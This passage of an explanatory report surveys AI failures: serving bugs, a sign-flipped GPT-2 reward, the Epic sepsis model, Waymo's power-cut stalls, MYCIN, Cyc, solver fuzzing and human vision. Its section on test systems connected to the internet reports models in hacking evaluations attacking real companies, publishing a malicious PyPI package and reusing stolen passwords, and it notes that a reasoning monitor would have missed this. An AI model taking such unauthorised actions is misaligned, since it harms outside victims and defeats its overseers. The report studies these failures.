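The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error.

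The third bug had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random from the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to a more precise format to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. For example, 0.4000 and 0.4005 are different numbers in the more precise format but round to the same number in bfloat16.

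Engineers added a workaround, which they removed on 26 August 2025 when they corrected the precision problem. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The error could also come and go depending on which operations ran before the shortcut and whether debugging tools were switched on.

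Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) publicly described two of the bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the first one began.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried new versions on small groups before these changes reached everyone. The scores did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints together looked like random variation. Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

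### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes that affected different users at different times.

The first change was a deliberate but poor trade-off, not a bug. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

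The second change, on 26 March, did contain a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the reasons for each edit remain available to it. Engineers meant the program to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it kept doing so at every turn for the rest of the session. As the model worked with less and less of its earlier reasoning, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

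The bug occurred only in sessions that had been left idle for an hour. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and normally no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

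By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026), and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

The more sensitive tests that Anthropic promised in 2025 would not necessarily have caught these three faults, which were in the software around the model and did not affect customers who used the model directly. Anthropic's new remedies include having more staff use exactly the version that customers have and improving automatic code review. When Anthropic gave the faulty code and related files to Claude Opus 4.7, the model found the deletion bug, which Opus 4.6 had missed. But Anthropic already knew that this code contained a bug, so the trial doesn't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

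### A reward with the wrong sign

A bug during training can change what a model learns to do. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of several continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to make this as large as possible:

objective = r − β × KL

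Here r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the new model's text differs from the original GPT-2's, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model might produce nonsense that happens to score well.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the ideal result of this training. Each continuation's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and two continuations that were equally likely before training score 1 and −1. After ideal training, the first is about 55 times as likely as the second.

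While reorganising the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training lowered the score while keeping the text close to natural language. In the example, the continuation scoring −1 would become 55 times as likely as the other. The researchers had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even after innocent openings.

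The bug affected the whole training run and needed no rare trigger. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that nobody noticed until training had finished, because the researchers were asleep. A check for crashes or garbled text would have found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest letting any rater halt a run that is going badly, as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers stop the production line.

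### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also fail in use when its software works as its developers intended. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

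In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. This means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time. MedCity News (2021) described the figure as the share of patients classified correctly, which is a different measure. It also reported that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients.

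Much of the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy came from Epic's use of billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the Michigan researchers considered these codes too imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting what the staff already know.

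Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses. It would, but the model would also miss more cases, and changing the threshold cannot change the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

The Michigan study came three years after the model's release. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals often install such tools without first testing them on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a hospital could not have relied on another's good result.

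Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals train on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The old model's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one's was between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 out of 100 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold that suited one system could be badly wrong at another. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis.

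The second version changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training data, so comparing the two versions can't show how much of the old model's weakness came from distribution shift. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old model.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day.

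Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had little trouble. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above normal, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

A small increase in requests from cars can cause a long delay. Suppose 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Cars seldom wait long at 30 requests a minute, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

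The trigger was therefore many cars needing help at once, which a test of one car at one dark signal could not reproduce. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Other effects also appeared only at scale. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, pointed out that some stranded cars blocked other Waymo cars. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

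Accounts of the size of this failure differ, although anyone on the street could see it. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. According to SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's filing left out these incidents.

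Waymo now gets an alert when its cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as having no power so that cars there ask for help less often. These changes should help in another power cut, but less so in other unfamiliar conditions. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a firework display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of charge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In November, California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways after problems at construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

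### Test systems connected to the internet

Several causes combined in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. Anthropic was testing models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions said that the model had no internet access. The instructions also set no limits on which systems the model could attack.

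The models went on to attack real organisations, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
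- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic noticed none of this for months. It began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The next day Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two victims it could reach had not noticed either. Its search relied on an AI agent and missed some test records. Staff found the January incident only in August, while preparing material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

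In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe everything they reached was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly.

The best evidence comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. The researchers then restarted the model from just before it committed to the PyPI plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still went ahead with the plan in about 45%, roughly the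 same share as without the added signs.

Telling the model plainly that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route to PyPI, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload the program. Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of runs when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier.

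Anthropic believes that isolating the test machines would have prevented all four incidents. But Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This suggests that the wrong setting was not the whole problem.

Tests before release had missed the behaviour because none combined mixed signs of reality and simulation with a task that had no permitted solution. In a new test that did, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These results are hard to apply to real use because the test is itself a simulation and models may recognise it as one. Anthropic also found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident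 because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### What incident reports leave out

These reports cover only failures that someone noticed and chose to publish, so they can't show which kind of failure is most common.

Most reports also omit the number needed to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic's July search found attacks in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But that total counts runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. If models had reached the internet in only 60 runs, the rate among those runs would have been one in ten.

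The organisation at fault often writes the report and decides what it includes. Waymo at first treated its count of stops as confidential. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote employees it had for each car. Such accounts can be unflattering. Anthropic's second explanation of the hacking incidents was more critical of its models than the first, but outsiders could not have corrected the first without the test records. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff. The Michigan researchers needed no such agreement because their hospital already had the sepsis model's scores and the patients' records.

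Incident databases make the record less dependent on any one company. The AI Incident Database and The Machine Record collect reports about many companies and give each incident its own entry, so readers can look for repeated failures. A reader comparing the December power cut with the July fireworks, for example, would see that Waymo's cars became stranded during both.

Incident databases contain mostly what journalists and companies reported, and a rise in entries may only mean that people are using AI more. Compulsory reporting with fixed definitions is better for measuring rates. California requires companies to count every stop of at least two minutes in which a driverless car cannot proceed without help, whether or not anyone complains. Dividing that count by the distance driven would give a rate that regulators could compare between companies and over time. Waymo objects that some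 of the stops are routine and that the cars did not always need the help.

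## Rule-based, learned and hybrid designs compared

Most of the recent incidents with detailed public reports involve learned systems, so they cannot show whether rule-based systems would have failed less. Rule-based systems have a longer history of failure, much of it from the 1970s and 1980s, when they were the main way to build programs with expert knowledge.

### MYCIN outside its domain

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It consisted of rules, each with a pattern and an action. MYCIN prompted the doctor for symptoms, test results and suspected bacteria, and stored the answers. When the stored facts matched a rule's pattern, it carried out the action. Otherwise it tried another rule.

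McCarthy (1984) reports in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE* that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. But he called such programs "brittle", meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limits.

MYCIN could fail in two different ways. If a doctor entered a bacterium that scientists had identified after the program was finished, it displayed "unrecognized response", which was no help, but the doctor knew to look elsewhere. If the doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

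MYCIN could store facts about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but it had no concept of illness or death, so none of its rules could compare the length of a treatment with the time the patient had left. McCarthy expected a doctor to know that a patient's diarrhoea also needed treatment, so the danger depended on who used the program. Experts disagreed about whether doctors could be trusted to understand the program's limits.

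### Cyc and common knowledge

Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to try to cure brittleness by giving a program general knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that when specialist knowledge fails, people fall back on knowledge that is less powerful but applies more widely. They planned to give Cyc encyclopedia facts, the common sense that encyclopedia writers assume readers have, and the ability to reason by analogy. For example, a doctor who has run out of ideas might compare the disease to an invading army and try to contain it.

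General knowledge of this kind could in principle prevent the cholera mistake. A program might contain the facts that severe diarrhoea removes water from the body, that people soon die without water, and that a treatment is useless if the patient dies before it works. Together, these facts would rule out treating the patient with antibiotics alone.

Cyc's staff wrote tens of millions of such statements by hand, which took about 2,000 person-years over four decades, according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). They saved work by making each statement as general as possible. For example, recording that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing, would take around 100 million statements. The staff instead connected Cyc to the standard classification of species and added one rule, which assumes that two groups share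 no members unless one contains the other.

Almost all of Cyc's rules, such as "People love their children", are true only by default and have exceptions. Cyc often builds arguments with a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus accept that a long chain of usually true steps can lead to an error. But Cyc records every step and the origin of every fact, so a person can find the step that went wrong, which is usually impossible with a neural network.

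Cyc was also limited by speed. It has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of problem, such as solving quadratic equations. As a fallback, its designers kept a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any question. Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Cyc therefore gives no answer to a question that none of its specialised programs can handle, much as MYCIN gave none for a bacterium it didn't know.

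It is hard to tell how much less brittle Cyc became. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, put questions to it in a short session in 1994 and told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for them. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Yuxi Liu (2025) puts the project's cost at $200 million and concludes that it failed, because the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came.

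Liu was judging Cyc as a route to general AI, a much harder goal than being more robust than MYCIN. According to Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, the project continues, but its owners restrict access and the open version contains only a small fraction of the knowledge. This makes it difficult for outsiders to test how Cyc handles unfamiliar problems.

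### Declining to answer

A rule-based system can detect that no rule applies and report this, but an ordinary neural network has no equivalent check. The mammogram classifier would return a score between 0 and 1 even for a photograph of a cat, because multiplying and adding pixel values always produces a number.

The network's confidence also doesn't reliably fall when its input is unfamiliar. In the simple classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, a total of 5 meant a 99.3% probability of cancer. If a software bug doubled every pixel value, the total would be 10 and the probability would rise to 99.995%, even though the image would be less like the training data.

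Rules can also give wrong answers without warning, so the two designs differ less sharply than this suggests. A rule checks only the conditions its author wrote down. MYCIN's advice on cholera came from rules whose conditions were met, so the program did not decline to answer.

Adding general rules makes a rule-based system more likely to answer unfamiliar cases wrongly. Suppose a medical program meets 100 unfamiliar cases. With only specialist rules, it answers 20 and gets 10 of those wrong. With general rules as well, it answers 80 and gets 20 of those wrong. It now gives 60 right answers instead of 10, but twice as many wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where larger models avoided fewer questions but often gave wrong answers instead. Cyc uses general rules to reduce brittleness, so it loses some of the protection of leaving unfamiliar cases unanswered.

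Developers can also train a network to abstain. One way is to add "don't know" to its possible answers and score the answers during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "don't know" scores 0. If the network has a probability p of being right, the average score for answering is

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 75%, so the network should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Developers can raise the penalty for a more dangerous task. With a loss of 99 points for each mistake, the network should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

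But this works on unfamiliar data only if the network's estimate of p is still accurate there, and a distribution shift can make that estimate wrong too. Developers can include strange images in training and label them "don't know", but only the kinds of strange image they thought of. A rule-based system can check exactly whether any of its rules applies to any input, but it has no exact test for whether the rule is right.

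### Bugs in logic solvers

Even correct rules can lead to wrong conclusions if the program that applies them has a bug. The best evidence comes from SMT solvers, which check whether any values satisfy a set of logical and mathematical conditions. For example, a solver might look for a whole number greater than 1 and less than 3. Many tools for verifying software depend on these solvers.

Researchers test solvers by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) present a very simple fuzzer, OpFuzz, in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*. OpFuzz replaces one operator in an existing formula with another that fits in the same place, such as "equals" with "greater than", and gives the new formula to two solvers, Z3 and CVC4. If one reports that a solution exists and the other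 reports that none does, at least one of them is wrong. Testers can therefore find errors without solving the formula themselves, but they miss any mistake that both solvers make.

A solver can handle one formula correctly and fail on another that differs by a single symbol. In one case, the solver CVC4 had to find two numbers whose product is 1, and it returned −3/2 and −1/2, whose product is 3/4. The bug disappeared when the researchers changed "equals 1" to "greater than 1".

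Over a year, OpFuzz found 819 confirmed bugs, 489 of which appeared in the solvers' default settings. Of the 819, 184 were soundness bugs, in which the solver is wrong about whether a solution exists. Z3 had 157 of these soundness bugs. People had reported fewer than 150 in Z3 in the four and a half years before researchers began fuzzing it heavily.

In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) tested seven mature solvers and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs. More recent tools use language models to prepare the tests. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had a language model read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate suitable formulas. In *Typed Template Fuzzing*, Maltsis and Winterer (2026) had a language model label the parts of existing test files so that a simple program could swap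 them.

| Study | Solvers | Confirmed bugs | Confirmed soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winterer and colleagues, 2019 to 2020 | Z3 and CVC4 | 819 | 184 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4 | 43 | 4 |
| Maltsis and Winterer, 2026 | Z3 and cvc5 | 37 | At least 1 |

The soundness bug that Maltsis and Winterer describe is easy to check by hand. The formula in effect requires two whole numbers whose product is 6.95232. No such numbers exist, but Z3 reported a solution.

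The falling totals may mean that the solvers have improved, but the studies used different tools and different amounts of testing. Three of the Z3 bugs that Sun and colleagues found had been there for more than six years, so the large campaign of 2019 and 2020 missed them.

These counts show that software can apply exact logical rules incorrectly. They do not measure how often a solver gives a wrong answer in normal use, because fuzzers generate formulas that few people would write. They also cannot be compared directly with a classifier's error rate. The proof checkers behind formally verified designs are much smaller than solvers, but *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that soundness bugs occasionally turn up even in the core of Lean, a widely used checker.

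Solver bugs are usually easier to remove than a network's mistakes. Developers had fixed 685 of the 819 bugs found in the OpFuzz campaign by the time the study appeared. Fixing one line of code can correct the solver's answers for every formula that depended on it. By contrast, after KataGo's developer trained the program on examples of the ring attack, attackers found slightly different rings that still worked.

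### Combining networks with rules

A hybrid may avoid some weaknesses of rule-based and learned designs, but it can also pass errors from one part to another. Suppose a network reads handwritten numbers and a program adds them up. The program always adds correctly, but the total depends on every digit the network reads. One network, CLIP, read 88% of handwritten digits correctly. At that rate, it would read all six digits of two three-digit numbers correctly only about 46% of the time.

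Rules can catch some of these errors if the input includes information that can be used to check the network's reading. For example, if the items a network reads from an invoice do not add up to the printed total, the program can detect a problem and refer the invoice to a person, even if the network was confident about every digit. Lenat and Marcus suggest a broader version in which a language model and a logic system check each other. A person might distrust a language model's claim if no logical argument supports it, and distrust a logical conclusion if nothing like it occurs in any human text. They do not report a test of this proposal.

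Planning is another way to combine designs. A planner uses a model of the world to predict the results of many possible plans, then picks the one with the best predicted result. A Go planner has the exact rules of the game, so it can misjudge the value of a position but not which positions are possible. A robot usually has to learn its world model from data, and the model may predict incorrectly in an unfamiliar room.

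Planning can make such errors more damaging, much as training a language model can reinforce answers that its reward model overrates. Suppose a world model badly overrates one plan in 1,000. A robot that picks a plan at random would choose an overrated one 0.1% of the time. If it instead compares 1,000 plans, it has a 63% chance of considering at least one overrated plan, and it will tend to choose that plan. More planning therefore helps if the world model is accurate but may do harm otherwise.

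The robot experiments by Kim and colleagues partly test whether learning to predict helps under changed conditions. Their method, which trains a robot to predict how its task will progress, gave steadier results across different kinds of change than OpenVLA-OFT did. But its training also included varied scenes, so the steadiness could have come from that variety, from learning to predict, or from both.

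None of these results compares the designs on equal terms. MYCIN's developers compared it with doctors, not with a learned system, and the solver studies counted bugs instead of wrong answers. In a fair comparison, researchers would put similar amounts of work into developing a rule-based, a learned and a hybrid system, give all three the same problems, then change those problems in the same way for each. They would also count refusals separately from wrong answers.

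Choosing which change in conditions to test is also difficult, because the designs often receive different inputs. New handwriting can make a network misread a puzzle in a photograph, but it has no effect on a logic program that receives the puzzle as typed symbols. MYCIN accepted only single words and standard phrases. A doctor interpreted the patient's condition, so the program never received the unfamiliar wording or blurred images that cause errors in learned systems. A test that supplied MYCIN with correct facts would make rules look more robust than they would be in a system that had to find the facts itself.

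In 1995 Lenat wrote that nobody knew how far a program could get without Cyc's kind of common sense, and that experiments would settle the question. Thirty years later, Chaudhri and colleagues wrote that AI researchers had still not settled it conclusively. They cite a survey of researchers' opinions, not of failure rates, in which 61.8% of participants thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

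### Where researchers have looked for weaknesses

One quick but imperfect way to compare the designs is by the weaknesses that researchers have reported for each. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, mapped this literature using AI Topics, an archive run by AAAI, a society of AI researchers. The archive supplied about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, including about 11,000 research papers. Most of the rest were news articles.

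The researchers sorted AI techniques into 14 categories and safety issues into 22, each with a list of typical terms. For each pairing of technique and issue, they counted the safety-related research papers from 2010 to 2018 that mentioned both. The counts draw on a small part of the archive, since only about 1,500 of its 111,000 documents were research papers that mentioned safety.

The map links adversarial attacks only to neural networks, and it links changes in the problem or the data mostly to knowledge representation, the field that includes rule-based systems. A design with few or no links to a problem does not necessarily handle it well. The experiments on image classifiers contradict the idea that networks cope fairly well with distribution shift, and the solver studies cast doubt on the idea that rules resist attack.

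The choice of terms explains part of the pattern. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put "distributional shift", a term from machine learning, in the same category as "belief revision", the process of changing a system's stored beliefs when new facts contradict them. Researchers who work on rule-based systems often write about belief revision, so their papers may account for much of the link. The grouping is reasonable because both terms concern adapting to something new, but a paper on belief revision need not report that any system failed.

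A search of AI papers for "adversarial examples" could easily miss work on solver fuzzing. A formula generated to make Z3 give a wrong answer is very close to an adversarial input, but the people who generate such formulas call them bug triggers and publish mainly in software research. Winterer and colleagues cite work of this kind from as early as 2009.

The map shows no link between reinforcement learning and safe exploration, the problem of letting a system try new actions without causing harm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the AI Topics archive may not cover the places where such research appears.

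A neglected design can also seem safe because few people study it. Suppose two designs are equally easy to attack, and 5% of the papers on each examine attacks. If there are 1,000 papers on the popular design, about 50 would report the weakness. If there are only ten on the neglected design, there is a 60% chance that none would.

Safety research has also lagged behind AI research as a whole. Work on knowledge representation peaked in the mid-1980s across AI research, but only in the early 1990s among papers that mentioned safety. Other techniques showed a similar delay, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimate at about five years. The estimate is rough because it compares the peaks of smoothed curves and there were few early safety papers. If the delay still holds, a design that became popular in 2025 might not have a substantial safety literature until about 2030. Hernández-Orallo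 and colleagues recommend that safety papers state which techniques they cover, which they leave out and why, so that readers can distinguish designs that passed a test from those that were never tested.

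## Human brains and brain-based designs compared with machine learning

Nobody has built a general AI by copying a brain, so most of the evidence about such designs comes from the brain itself. People can usually recognise a friend in fog or read a word with a letter missing. A design that kept these abilities might fail less under unfamiliar conditions than today's networks do. Experiments on vision have measured the human advantage.

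### Distorted images

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three image networks on pictures distorted in 12 ways. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. These networks cannot send signals back to earlier stages of processing, so the short viewing time made the comparison fairer by leaving the brain little time to do so.

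People and networks did about equally well on two colour changes. People did slightly better on three other distortions, including low contrast, and much better on seven, including blur, rotation and random noise. Under strong noise, one network answered "bottle" almost every time.

The researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion recognised pictures with that distortion better than people did, but the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture, including one type of noise, recognised only 11% to 14% of pictures with another type of noise, though the two types look much alike to people. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on the missing type scored above 70%.

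Three years later the gap had narrowed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks matched or beat people on most sets, but people still did better on five, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures. The largest gains came from training on more pictures, up to 940 million, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet has. Some distortions, such as the removal of colour, were probably familiar to networks trained on so much data. People might also have scored higher with more time to look.

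Two observers with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes. To measure this, the researchers used

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, that is 16 points above chance out of a possible 32, so their error consistency is 0.5. Higher accuracy did not always make a network's mistakes more like people's. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, was right on 83% of the altered pictures but had an error consistency with people of only 0.17, while ResNet-50, an ordinary network, was right on 56% and scored 0.21.

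Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data from 2021 after grouping the distortions by how hard people found them. Networks trained on pictures and captions made the most human-like mistakes overall, but people's mistakes still resembled other people's more than any network's. Human accuracy also varied less across distortions, while a network might do very well on one and fail badly on another. Xu and colleagues tested models such as CLIP, not the largest commercial models of 2026. Saxena and colleagues, who did not test people, found similar unevenness in newer models, which lost the most accuracy when pictures were stretched or resized.

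### Adversarial images that sway people

An attacker can calculate gradients for a network but not for a brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore designed images to fool ten networks at once, hoping the images would also affect people. They blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of the 255 grey levels, which is visible but does not normally mislead someone with time to look.

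The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the added pattern upside down, which changed the image just as much but had almost no effect on networks. Participants made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up.

The pattern could also influence which animal people chose. When the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane, and people still had to answer cat or dog, they chose the animal the pattern was designed to suggest more than half the time.

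*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect in what appears to be the same experiment. It also reports three larger experiments in which people compared two altered versions of one picture for as long as they liked. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | People | Largest change per pixel | Effect |
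|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a picture after a brief glimpse | 38 | 32 grey levels | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the upside-down pattern |
| Pick the more cat-like of two cat pictures, one altered to look more like a cat and one less | 389 | 2 to 16 grey levels | 3 to 5 points above chance |
| Pick the more cat-like of two pictures of something else, one with a "cat" pattern and one with its mirror image | 396 | 2 to 16 grey levels | 5 to 7 points above chance |
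| Pick the more cat-like of two pictures of something else, one with a "cat" pattern and one with a "truck" pattern | 389 | 2 to 16 grey levels | 5 to 7 points above chance |

Cats and trucks are examples of the several kinds of object used in these experiments. The last task gives the best evidence that the patterns mean something to people, because people answered differently about the same two pictures when asked which was "more truck-like" instead of "more cat-like". But in the brief-glimpse experiment, the pattern may have hidden useful details. Without a time limit, people still made errors 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the control.

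The effect on people is real but small. With changes of at most two grey levels, people followed the pattern in 52% of trials in the last task, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that the researchers had not used to design the images followed it in 85.3%.

An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. It found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. The later experiments had stronger controls than the work that paper criticised, so they are better evidence that an effect exists. In both sets of studies, images designed to fool networks were much less effective on people.

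Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people resist being fooled when they have time to look. Feedback between areas of the brain may correct the first impression. Or people may be just as easy to fool, but with different images that nobody knows how to find.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

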